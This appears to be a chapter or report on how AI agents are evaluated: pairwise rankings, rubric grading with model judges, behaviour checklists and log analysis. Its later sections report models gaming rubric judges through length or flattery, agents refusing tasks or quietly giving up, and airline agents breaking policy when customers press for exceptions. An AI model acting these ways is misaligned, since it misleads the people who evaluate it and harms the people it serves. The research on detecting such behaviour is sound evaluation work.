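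The organisers allowed any method, including scripts, because a ban on scripts would have required them to keep explaining what was allowed and checking that teams complied. They paid the top three teams $7,000, $4,000 and $3,000. Separately, each of five advisers chose one team for a $1,000 research prize after reading about the methods and watching a video of each agent. The advisers could also look at the scores.

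Two advisers chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt and one chose KAIROS. KABasalt and KAIROS had both scored below the organisers' own baseline agent. The research prizes depended on the taste of five people, but let the organisers reward promising research without asking the judges to overrate the waterfalls its agents made.

Evaluators can also use comparisons to measure other qualities by changing the question. In 2021 the organisers asked raters which of two agents behaved more like a person, and used the answers to award a prize for the most human-like agent.

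### RoboArena

*RoboArena* uses comparisons to rank agents that control real robots. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) set it up at seven academic institutions that had the same model of robot arm. A central server picks two agents at random. The evaluator chooses a task, arranges the objects and runs both agents one after the other from closely matched starting conditions. The comparisons are double-blind, so the evaluator sees only the agents' network addresses. Afterwards the evaluator gives each agent a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice in writing.

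The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, which isn't true when evaluators choose their own tasks. Both agents succeed at a very easy task and fail at one that is far too hard, so the choice between them reveals little about their abilities. The researchers therefore extended the model to sort comparisons into hidden groups of tasks. Each group has its own difficulty, and an agent can be stronger in some groups than in others.

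In the first study, evaluators made 612 comparisons, each between two of seven agents on the same task. To check the ranking from these comparisons, evaluators also ran the other five agents on every task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts, and the researchers ranked all seven by average progress. The comparisons reproduced this reference ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. Some of that advantage arose because the reference ranking came from the same tasks and evaluators as the comparisons.

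Evaluators regularly gave two agents the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. Preferences can therefore reflect differences in quality that progress scores miss, but a highly rated agent may be no better at finishing tasks than the one ranked below it.

People choosing between two attempts still disagreed about what counts as success. Navasardyan and colleagues compared their own quality score, which depends heavily on whether the robot reached its goal, with the choices of RoboArena evaluators. When one attempt had succeeded and the other had failed, the score matched the evaluators' choices 91% of the time. Some of the mismatches came from evaluators who counted lifting an object as success even though the robot later dropped it.

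RoboArena has since grown to 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 rollouts as of July 17, 2026, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). Other researchers use its ratings to check whether simulated tests predict real performance. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.97 across eight agents, and *MESA* (2026) finds broadly the same order as RoboArena, with one disagreement in the middle of the ranking.

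In June 2026, one of RoboArena's maintainers wrote in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (Pertsch, 2026) that they had found some evidence of manipulation and had taken steps to protect the benchmark. According to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that volunteered as evaluators often did not complete all their assigned comparisons. The leaderboard now marks agents with few comparisons, one of which was competing for first place.

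Missing comparisons distort a ranking if they are not missing at random. An agent with 50 wins and 50 losses has a win rate of 50%, but the rate rises to 62.5% if 20 of the losses go unreported. Hiding the agents' names may not prevent selective reporting. Teams run their agents on their own servers, so a team that also evaluates agents could notice when its own is in use.

Even honestly collected data may be too sparse to rank every agent. Bradley–Terry normally puts every agent in order, however small the differences. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) found that these orders are often wrong when there are few trials. Its method ranks agents by average success or progress and leaves a pair unranked until there is enough evidence. Evaluators set a limit, such as 5%, on the chance that the published ranking contains any error. In tests that included RoboArena data, the method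 needed up to 50% fewer robot trials than other methods with such a guarantee.

### The best agent may still fail

A rater can choose the better of two attempts even if both failed, so an agent can top a ranking without being able to do the task. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap between rank and ability can be. It reports 5,699 blinded comparisons run at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, in September and October 2026. The agents were three general-purpose AI models (including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5) and five models designed to control robots.

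Among the five specialised models, MolmoAct2 came first in all six task categories. In this part of the analysis, the attempt that made more progress won. The researchers estimated that MolmoAct2 would score 58% to 77% against an average opponent, depending on the category, with a tie counting as half a win. But it completed only 6% to 13% of the tasks, and no agent completed more than 13% in any category.

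Anchors, entrants whose ability people already understand, partly solve this problem. In the 2022 BASALT results, GoUp scored well above the random agent and well below both human players on every task. A reader can conclude that it had learned something useful but was far below expert level. Without the anchors, its score of 0.73 would show only that it beat the other teams.

We still can't tell from the anchors how often GoUp succeeded. Its average score is about 59% of the way from the random agent's to the weaker human's, but this isn't the share of tasks it completed. It might have lost to the humans because its animal pens were empty, or because they were complete but ugly. A recording of someone only just completing the task would be a more informative anchor. If judges usually preferred GoUp's attempts to that recording, GoUp would probably be succeeding, although some judges might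 prefer an attractive failure.

Human baselines are also useful outside pairwise comparison. *RoboDojo* (2026) tested 30 agents on simulated robots and had three expert operators control the same robots under the same success criteria and time limits. The leaderboard includes the human results for reference but does not rank them.

A more direct solution is to record whether each attempt succeeded as well as which was better. Nguyen and colleagues base their main ranking on those success records. Their model has the same form as Bradley–Terry, but the agent's opponent is the task:

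P(agent succeeds) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is the agent's ability and β is the task's difficulty. If both agents succeed, the estimate of β falls, and if both fail, it rises. A draw in a simple preference vote could mean that both succeeded or that both failed.

### Preferences that go in circles

A single list of ratings assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Preferences that break this rule are called intransitive. They can arise even when every judge is consistent, because agents have different strengths. Suppose three agents finish in this order on three equally common tasks:

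| Task | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caves | A | B | C |
| Waterfalls | B | C | A |
| Houses | C | A | B |

A beats B on caves and houses, B beats C on caves and waterfalls, and C beats A on waterfalls and houses. Each agent wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and loses two thirds with the other. If all pairs meet equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives the three agents equal ratings and wrongly predicts that both agents in every pair are equally likely to win.

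The ranking also depends on which other agents are in the pool. If C drops out, A ranks ahead of B. If someone adds an exact copy of C instead, B moves ahead of A, even though A still wins two thirds of their direct comparisons. This happens because B usually beats both C and its copy, while A usually loses to them.

BASALT's top three teams in 2021 each scored highest on a different task, so such differences in strengths do occur. Evaluators can check for the problem by comparing the actual win rate for each pair of agents with the rate the model predicts. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, separate rankings for each type of task will be more informative than an overall one.

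The choice of test sites can matter as much as the choice of opponents. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split their sites into two random halves and ranked the agents separately in each. For two types of robot, the two rankings put about 85% of agent pairs in the same order. For a third, a low-cost arm called the SO-101, the figure was only 59%, compared with about 50% expected from two unrelated rankings.

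## Grading with rubrics

A ranking shows which agent's attempts people prefer, but not what is missing from them. Evaluators can find that out by grading each attempt against a rubric's written criteria. Partial work then earns credit, and anyone who disagrees with the score can point to the criterion they would have marked differently.

### Writing the criteria

Someone who knows the work lists what a good result needs, gives each criterion a weight and marks any that the result is useless without. They also write down what evidence the grader should accept. Suppose a company asks an agent to book a venue for a 40-person workshop on 12 May. An experienced organiser might write this rubric:

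| Criterion | Weight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compares at least three venues | 15 | The trajectory shows three venues' pages for 12 May |
| Chooses a venue that holds 40 people | 25 | Capacity on the venue's page |
| Stays within the budget | 25 | Total price on the booking form |
| Books the venue for 12 May (essential) | 20 | A confirmed entry in the venue's booking system |
| Sends the organiser the address and price | 15 | A sent message containing both |

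One agent compares four venues, chooses a suitable one within the budget, fills in the form and messages the organiser, but never completes the booking. It scores 80% even though the workshop has no venue. Without the evidence column, a grader might accept the agent's own message as proof of a booking.

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a benchmark of phone tasks, describes an almost identical case. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.80 on a ride-booking task without booking the ride. It correctly reported the fare and arrival time but stopped at the final "Request" button.

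### Three ways to combine the criteria

The 80% is a weighted sum, which adds up the weights of the criteria the agent met and divides by the total. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a run passes only if it meets every criterion. A third option is to check the essential criterion before adding anything up, and give a zero if the agent missed it. The rules treat these runs very differently:

| Run | Weighted sum | All-or-nothing | Essential criterion first |
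|---|---|---|---|
| A: does everything except book | 80 | Fail | 0 |
| B: books a suitable venue without comparing others | 85 | Fail | 85 |
| C: books a venue over budget and doesn't tell the organiser | 60 | Fail | 60 |

The weighted sum puts A well ahead of C, even though only C booked a room. Giving the booking more weight is an awkward fix, because it would need more than half the points for an agent that only makes a booking to outscore one that does everything else.

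The all-or-nothing rule gives no credit to either A or B, although most organisers would be happy with B. Checking the essential criterion first produces a more sensible ranking, but it still gives 75 points to an agent that books a room for 20 people, so capacity should probably be essential too. Each additional essential criterion brings this rule closer to all-or-nothing.

All-or-nothing scores also depend on how many criteria the rubric divides the task into. If an agent meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently, it passes 77% of tasks with five criteria and 60% of tasks with ten. Splitting one criterion into two can therefore lower an agent's score even if its work stays the same.

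Some tasks justify requiring an agent to meet every criterion. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents on requests such as booking the user's usual restaurant, where the agent has to work out some details from the user's history and ask about others. The 130 tasks average about five criteria each, and an agent succeeds only if it meets all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 met 91.6% of the criteria for carrying out the required actions and 69.4% of those for making the choices the user wanted, but it succeeded on only 47.7% of tasks. The low figure is fair because a table at the wrong restaurant is no use to the user. The separate scores for actions and choices show that the choices were the main problem.

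Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, put a safety check before the sum:

task score = safety × (0.80 × completion + 0.20 × robustness)

Safety is scored 1 or 0, and an agent that scores 0, for example by deleting data without permission, gets 0 overall. Robustness measures how well the agent recovers from tool errors. Zero completion doesn't make the overall score 0, so an agent could in principle score 0.20 for handling errors well without completing any of the task. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks with 3 to 12 criteria each, reports both the average score and the share of tasks on which the agent met every criterion. Reporting both takes little extra work and lets readers see whether an average of 80% comes from tasks that were mostly finished or from a mix of complete and failed tasks.

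### PaperBench's tree of criteria

A flat list of criteria becomes hard to manage for a large project. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate machine-learning papers by writing all the code from scratch, and arranged each paper's rubric as a tree. The tree starts with a general requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, and branches into more specific ones until an expert who knows the paper could check each in less than 15 minutes.

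These final criteria are the tree's leaves. The grader marks each leaf pass or fail, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. A leaf's influence therefore depends on the whole path above it. Suppose a paper has two equally important contributions, one split into two equally weighted leaves and the other into 50. Each leaf under the first contribution counts for 25% of the total score, and each leaf under the second counts for 1%. In a flat list with equal weights, the second contribution would dominate the score just because someone described it in more detail.

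Some leaves check whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper. Matching the results would be enough to show a replication, but the other two types give agents credit for getting part of the way. Because of this partial credit, the score is not the share of papers an agent replicated. An agent built on OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% on the full rubrics and 43.4% on a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code.

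The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 leaves in total. Each rubric took several weeks to write and review with one of the paper's original authors, and the team had difficulty training other people to write rubrics well enough. Grading a single attempt could take an expert tens of hours.

The team therefore built a model judge and tested it on partial replications of five papers that people had graded leaf by leaf. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the judge was right on 83% of leaves, averaged across papers, and cost about $66 per paper. With o1, it was right on 84% but cost $830 per paper. Random guessing was right on 48%.

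The 17% error rate probably doesn't apply to weak attempts. If the judge passed 17% of unmet leaves whatever the agent submitted, even a worthless attempt would score about 17%. But the agent built on o3-mini averaged only 2.6%, so the judge must have passed unmet leaves far less often when grading its work. Attempts that come closer to a replication are harder to grade, and stronger agents will produce more of them.

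### Judging one screenshot at a time

A judge can be much too generous even when the criteria are simple. iOSWorld has 133 tasks in 26 simulated iPhone apps, with 1,123 criteria in total. A coding agent drafted the tasks and rubrics, and people then carried out every task by hand. They corrected 44 of the 175 candidate tasks, some because a criterion referred to a state the app could not reach.

Jang and colleagues compared two ways of using GPT-5.4 Mini as the judge. In one, the judge read the whole trajectory before marking the criteria. In the other, it looked at one step at a time, and a criterion counted as met if the judge passed it at any step. People graded the same 128 runs, which came from an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 and had 1,094 criteria in total.

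| | Whole trajectory | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria wrongly passed | 79 | 188 |
| Agreement with people on criteria (kappa) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Agreement with people on task success (kappa) | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The step-by-step judge gave a mean rubric score of 0.83, while people gave 0.70. People considered about 67% of the criteria met and the remaining 360 or so unmet. The step-by-step judge passed about half of these unmet criteria, and the whole-trajectory judge passed about a fifth.

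The scoring rule explains much of this. This agent's runs averaged 34 steps, so the judge had about 34 chances to pass each criterion by mistake. If the mistakes were independent, an error rate of 2% per step would lead it to pass about half of the unmet criteria. The rule also keeps credit for work that the agent later undoes, such as adding an item to a shopping basket and then removing it.

The whole-trajectory judge also wrongly failed 69 criteria, which nearly cancelled out its 79 false passes in the average score. It passed 39.1% of the 128 checked runs, while the published success rate for the same agent and judge is 51.9%. The published score therefore probably comes from different runs, and the judge's accuracy on those runs could be different.

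### Subgoals that depend on each other

In the venue rubric, an agent can miss one criterion and still meet the others. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 305 desktop-computer tasks in which each subgoal must be complete before the next can begin. A language model drafted the 2,814 subgoals, and people checked and corrected them. For each step in recorded runs, annotators then marked which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

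This produced 67,264 labels and took more than 5,000 person-hours. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours. A reviewer labelled each task before seeing the annotator's labels, so the researchers could measure how often people agreed. The table compares that agreement with the performance of the best model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. The F1 scores account for both false positives and false negatives, and 100 is perfect.

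| Label | Kappa between people | F1, second person | F1, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step targets | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was almost as good as a second person at recognising completion, but much worse on feasibility and progress. It marked subgoals infeasible in 5.1% of cases, while people did so in 15.3%. Judging all 305 tasks cost about $250.

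The benchmark's main score counts the tasks in which the judge found that the agent had completed every subgoal that people considered feasible. The judge's final verdicts on each subgoal matched the human labels 94.1% of the time, and a second person's matched them 95.6% of the time. The benchmark's findings about which kinds of action make progress are less reliable because they depend on the judge's progress labels, which are its worst weakness.

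The choice between partial credit and all-or-nothing affects the ranking here:

| Agent | Feasible subgoals completed | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 74.8% |

The 2.9-point difference in completed tasks could easily be due to chance, but GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.4-point lead on subgoals clearly didn't result in more finished tasks. One possible reason is that it failed later in its tasks. In a chain of ten subgoals, an agent that gets stuck on the second earns 10% and one that gets stuck on the last earns 90%, although each made one mistake and neither finished. Another possibility is bias, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge. Wang and colleagues note that it ranked four other models above itself on complete tasks, but the three GPT-5.6 models scored highest on subgoals.

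### Stage scores in robotics

Robotics researchers often give partial credit for completing stages of a task. A robot putting a cup on a shelf might get 25 points for reaching the cup, 50 for grasping it, 75 for lifting it and 100 for placing it. These scores distinguish an agent that never reaches the cup from one that lifts it but drops it before placing it.

*A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (2026) replaces the hand-written stages with a model that continuously estimates progress from the video, and reports the share of rollouts that ever reached 25%, 50% or 75%. The table shows three agents on the real-robot tasks of RoboDojo, the benchmark mentioned earlier for its human baseline.

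| Agent | Reached 25% | Reached 50% | Reached 75% | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85.3% | 60.6% | 38.8% | 17.1% |
| Spirit v1.5 | 66.7% | 29.2% | 7.5% | 0% |
| StarVLA-α | 37.6% | 15.3% | 7.1% | 1.8% |

More than half of the π0.5 rollouts that reached 75% still failed. Spirit v1.5 got started on tasks much more often than StarVLA-α but never finished one. Judging by its percentages, StarVLA-α succeeded in about three of 170 rollouts, a tiny lead, so the stage scores are better evidence of a difference between these two agents.

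A developer can use the progress scores to see where rollouts stall, but they are poor substitutes for a success rate. The toolkit uses the highest progress reached in a rollout, so a robot that drops the cup keeps its earlier score. A score of 75 also doesn't mean that three quarters of the difficulty is over, because placing the cup may be harder than everything before it.

### Choosing, weighting and applying criteria

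People have to decide what belongs in a rubric, even though it looks more objective than a single overall verdict. One organiser may require the agent to compare three venues, while another only cares that the room is suitable. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic imbalance in 12,956 criteria for judging written answers to 500 prompts. Criteria that require an answer to contain something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether the answer is correct or avoids something undesirable carried only 8.6%. The paper notes that listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong.

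The weights are also a matter of judgment. Wu and colleagues give completion a weight of 0.80 and robustness 0.20 because, they argue, finishing the task is the main objective. That supports giving completion more weight, but not 0.80 in particular. Evaluators can test how much the choice matters by recalculating the scores with other reasonable weights. In the venue example, run A beats run C whenever the booking has less weight than the budget and the message combined. If reasonable people could disagree about whether it should have less, the order of the two runs isn't reliable.

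Some wordings of criteria leave more to the grader's judgment than others. The whole-trajectory judge in iOSWorld made no errors on 27 criteria about tapping or selecting something, but it was wrong on 15.1% of the criteria about whether the agent reported the right information. OSWorld-Pro gives the example of a step that adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug. Graders could reasonably disagree about whether that step is progress.

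Graders can agree on a criterion that doesn't matter. If the venue rubric gave points for opening a booking website, graders would agree almost perfectly, but the points wouldn't show whether the workshop had a room. Deleting every disputed criterion from iOSWorld's rubrics would raise agreement, but it would tend to keep the criteria about taps and remove the ones about whether the agent gave the right answer. A better test of a criterion is whether meeting it helps predict if the person who asked for the work would accept the result.

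Some studies can't measure disagreement between people. To check iPrefBench's model judge, two people each labelled a separate set of 50 runs. The judge agreed with them on 95.7% of the criteria (kappa 0.89) and on whether the run succeeded in 97.0% of runs (kappa 0.94). That is strong evidence that the judge reproduces the verdict of whoever did the labelling. But if one person was stricter than the other about what counts as the user's usual order, no run would show the difference, because only one of them labelled each run.

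iOSWorld's validation has the same gap, because its four annotators also graded separate runs. The judge's kappa on task success ranged from 0.64 with one annotator to 0.92 with another. Those annotators may have had different standards, or one may have received harder cases. Having everyone grade the same 20 runs would have helped to separate the two explanations at little extra cost.

### Training agents on rubric scores

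Developers also use rubric scores as rewards, especially for tasks that no program can check, and this can work well. *DRACO* (2026) trained tool-using agents without telling them whether they had succeeded. A model wrote criteria for each task based on the agents' attempts, and a model judge scored the attempts and identified which steps deserved credit. Success on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, rose by 15.9 points. The trained agent did at least as well as one trained on the true success signal with the same budget.

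A model trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The bias might favour long answers, flattery or answers that claim success. Training can raise the score through the bias alone while the true quality stays the same or falls.

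Mahmoud and colleagues measured this on written answers to medical and science questions, so their results may not carry over exactly to agents that take actions. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals they looked at the criteria the model had just learned to satisfy, according to its training judge, and calculated the weighted share that three stronger models all rejected:

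| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was undeserved. The model trained with this judge peaked at step 200 on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with criteria written by doctors, and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end.

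In about a third of the cases where judges gave undeserved credit, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. Splitting such criteria should help, as long as the rubric writer also divides the weight between the parts.

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, the three stronger models compared its answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

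The imbalance in the criteria probably contributed to the decline, since a model can earn most of the points by adding material. But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether a more balanced rubric would prevent it. They also trained only one model per setting and used other models for all the quality judgments.

Several teams try to close such loopholes in advance:

- *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) gives an agent no reward if it does anything on a list of forbidden behaviours, such as rebooting the system.
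- *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, gives unfinished runs a fixed penalty instead of a rubric score. It also penalises agents for leaving out their written reasoning, which could otherwise be a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training begins.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the agent never optimises for exactly the same rubric twice.

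*Rubric Dropout* also shows how to detect the problem during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from a different model family grades the same responses as the training judge. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is more lenient. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's scores fall, the agent is probably learning to get higher scores from the training judge without doing the task better.

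Both judges in this check use the same rubric, so they can agree that an answer meets every criterion and still miss a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues found the decline in factual correctness only by asking for judgments without the rubric. For agents, checking the final result can also reveal such faults. The gain in *DRACO* is convincing because AppWorld measured whether the agent had completed the tasks, not how well it had met the criteria used in training.

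## Checking a run for specific behaviours

A check of the final result can miss problems in the steps the agent took. An airline's AI agent can change the right booking after changing another customer's by mistake, or after running the same search 40 times. A behavioural checklist covers events like these, and a person, a program or a model can mark which ones occurred in a run.

A checklist only records what happened, while a rubric grades how good the work was. A checklist might include "Sent the customer a message after changing the booking", but "Gave the customer a clear summary" belongs in a rubric because someone has to decide how clear the summary was. Evaluators can turn a checklist into a rubric by weighting its items, and some researchers use the word "rubric" for both.

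### Choosing the items

Most checklists combine milestones, prohibited acts, side effects and repeated actions. For the flight-change agent, the items might include:

| Kind | Item | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Looked up the reservation before proposing a flight | A database query for that reservation, earlier than the first message naming a new flight |
| Prohibited act | Charged the card without permission | A payment with no agreement from the customer before it |
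| Side effect | Changed another booking | A difference in any other reservation between the start and end of the rollout |
| Repeated action | Got stuck on a search | The same search, with the same dates, three times in a row |

Each checklist item should be specific enough that two reviewers can point to the same line of the record as evidence for it. "Was careful with the customer's money" is too vague. Items often need to specify the order of events too. Otherwise, an agent that charges the card and then asks for permission could pass an item that only checks whether it asked. Some items also need a "not applicable" option. An agent that gave up before the payment stage did not charge the card without permission, but the record doesn't show whether it would have asked.

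Evaluators can find milestones by working out which states every successful rollout must pass through. If they copy the steps of one reference solution instead, they will penalise agents that take a different route. They can usually find prohibited acts in the instructions or the company's policy, and usually identify repeated actions to check for by reading failed rollouts. Side effects are the hardest to list, because an agent can damage things that aren't mentioned in the task, and model judges are poor at noticing this. Comparing the whole database before and after the rollout catches changes that nobody thought to list.

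### Questions about the Minecraft agents

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) includes the answers that the 2022 BASALT judges gave to detailed questions about each pair of videos. Direct questions covered concrete achievements, such as finding a cave, and judges could credit the left player, the right player or both. Comparative questions covered qualities such as how human each player seemed, and judges could choose one player or call a draw.

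Every comparison included at least one direct question and four to seven comparative ones. Together with the overall choices, these questions produced 27,905 answers. The work took 273 hours, an average of just over five minutes per pair.

The answers to the specific questions help explain why GoUp, the winning agent, lost to the human players on the waterfall task. GoUp made waterfalls about as often as the human players did, but it did worse on every other question about the task, including whether it chose a good location and took a good photograph. Recording only whether it made a waterfall would have missed those differences.

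In the cave task, GoUp often failed to find a cave, although it was reasonably good at searching and at reaching places likely to have one. Milani and colleagues suggest that the weak point may be the part of the agent that recognises caves. This gives its developers something more specific to test than a low rating would.

One recommended check on the judges' answers is to have them assess an agent that acts at random. It should score badly on every question except the one about causing the least harm. If it scores well on any other question, the judges may be answering carelessly or the question may be too easy to satisfy. An agent that achieves nothing may also break nothing, so a good harm score means little unless the agent also reached some milestones.

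Only the direct questions are checklist items in the strict sense, because their answers show whether something happened in the run, whereas the comparative answers depend on which opponent the run is compared with.

### Testing rare situations on purpose

A checklist can record only situations that occur during a run. If an agent's partner stops responding in 1% of games, a sample of 100 games will contain no such case more than a third of the time. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) created the rare situations themselves. They borrowed the idea from unit testing in software, where a programmer writes down an input and the output the code should give.

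Their agents played a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The pair earns 20 points for each soup it serves and nothing for anything else. Each test places the agent in a prepared situation and checks whether it responds correctly within a time limit:

| Situation | Response that passes |
|---|---|
| A finished soup is standing on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
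| The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down on a counter |
| The agent is blocking its partner's path | Move out of the way |
| The partner stands still | Take over the partner's jobs |

The researchers first brainstormed situations, then turned each into concrete cases where the right response would be obvious to a person. They made several versions of each case with small changes, such as moving the objects on the counters, because a trained agent's behaviour can depend on details that shouldn't matter. They also watched agents play, and played with them in unusual ways, to find situations they had missed.

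The test results and the average reward often led to different conclusions. In one experiment, starting training games from situations in recorded games between people raised the agents' test scores, but their average reward with a set of simulated partners stayed the same or fell. A developer looking only at reward would have seen no reason to keep the change.

In another experiment, the agents trained with a mixture of two types of simulated partner instead of one. Their reward rose substantially but their test scores stayed about the same, probably because reward was measured with the same kind of mixture. The agents had adapted to those partners without getting noticeably better at handling surprises.

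None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the tests. A hand-designed planning agent scored 86% on unusual kitchen situations and 95% on unusual partners, which suggests that the tests were fair. It also scored 75% on tests meant to require remembering the partner's earlier actions, although it kept almost no memory. Knott and colleagues take this as a sign that the tests reward reasonable behaviour in general. Passing a "memory" test is therefore weak evidence that an agent has memory.

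The researchers dropped situations where the right response was unclear. These were rare in Overcooked but would be common in customer service or household help. One option the researchers suggest is to accept any of several reasonable responses.

### Milestones and failures in robot trials

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM team, 2025) uses intermediate milestones to evaluate robots trained on many tasks. Evaluators filled in a form of milestones for each task on real robots, and a program checked the milestones in simulation. The study reports the resulting task-completion score as well as the success rate.

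The real trials were blind and in random order, usually with 50 rollouts per task for each agent under each set of conditions. The team also used a quality check to measure how reliable the forms were. Such a check is useful even when the questions look simple, because an evaluator can miss a brief grasp or tick the wrong box after hours of watching robots.

A single yes-or-no check can explain much of a low success rate. In one simulated task, a robot had to turn a cup upside down and succeeded in 33.5% of 200 rollouts. It never left its starting pose in 89 of them, so it succeeded in 67 of the 111 rollouts in which it moved, or 60%. A developer who saw only the success rate might try to improve how the robot handles cups, when the larger problem was getting it to start. The robot did not freeze when the researchers changed the test conditions.

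Another task, turning a mug the right way up, had a higher success rate on the real robot than in simulation. The simulation stopped at a fixed time even if the robot was about to finish, while a human operator decided when to end a real trial. When the team cut the real trials off at the same point, the success rate on the real robot was similarly low. A checklist item for "time ran out while the robot was still making progress" would flag this problem.

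Comparisons between agents also need the same checklist and the same people scoring them. *SiMDex* (2026), a study of robot hands, scores each part of a task on a fixed list of observable steps. It uses the same list, starting positions and scorers for both methods it compares. On some tasks, the evaluation team also decides when one part is complete and the robot should receive its next instruction. A mistake in that decision could change the rest of the run as well as the score for that step.

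### Log analysis

People evaluating robots often mark items while they watch. Those evaluating a language model agent can do it afterwards by going through the record of the run, which may be thousands of steps long. This is called log analysis, and it covers the agent's instructions and tools, everything the agent did and wrote, and the final grading.

In May 2026, Kirgis and colleagues argued that evaluations of agents are not credible unless evaluators check the runs for specific behaviours. A pass or fail cannot confirm what people who rely on a benchmark score usually infer from it: that the agent has the ability being tested, that this ability will be useful outside the test, and that the agent is safe to deploy.

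In some of their strongest cases, the score was too low. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, the accepted range for numerical answers was too narrow, which led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab, raised an agent's performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software. The logs also showed that some agents had refused a task or quietly stopped trying, which the score counted as inability.

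Their τ-bench study provides a case about safe deployment. After removing the faulty airline tasks described earlier, Kirgis and colleagues took the 13 remaining tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. A model judge then looked for rollouts in which the agent gave in. Its instructions amount to a short checklist:

1. Does a written policy forbid what the customer wants, given the facts?
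2. Did the customer press for an exception?
3. Did the agent then break the policy, or promise to, in order to satisfy that request?

The judge counts a rollout only if all three answers are yes. If an agent cancels the wrong booking by accident, the rollout does not count, because the customer did not persuade the agent to cancel it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same score on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. An airline choosing between them would want to know about this difference, though the ratio is imprecise because it comes from only 13 tasks. An improper refund changes the database and should fail the benchmark's ordinary check, but harmful and harmless failures both score zero.

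### From labels to conclusions

Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding what the analysis is for before choosing the items. If the aim is to find rare disasters, such as an agent deleting a database, the search should flag anything suspicious, because people can easily check a few false alarms. If the aim is to measure how often a behaviour occurs or whether it is correlated with failure, false alarms and missed cases both matter.

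The log also has to contain the evidence needed to judge each item. For example, nobody can tell whether an agent broke a rule if the log leaves out the instructions. Evaluators should then refine the items on some rollouts and test them against human labels on others.

The human and model reviews of τ-bench tasks mentioned earlier show why that test is necessary. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that the researchers' own review found faulty, and recall is the share of faulty tasks that the reviewer flagged.

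| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at Amazon | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

The models missed very little, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Claude's were wrong. The models are useful for deciding what people should read, but less useful for a final count. The high recall may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers did their review after seeing an initial set of automatic results.

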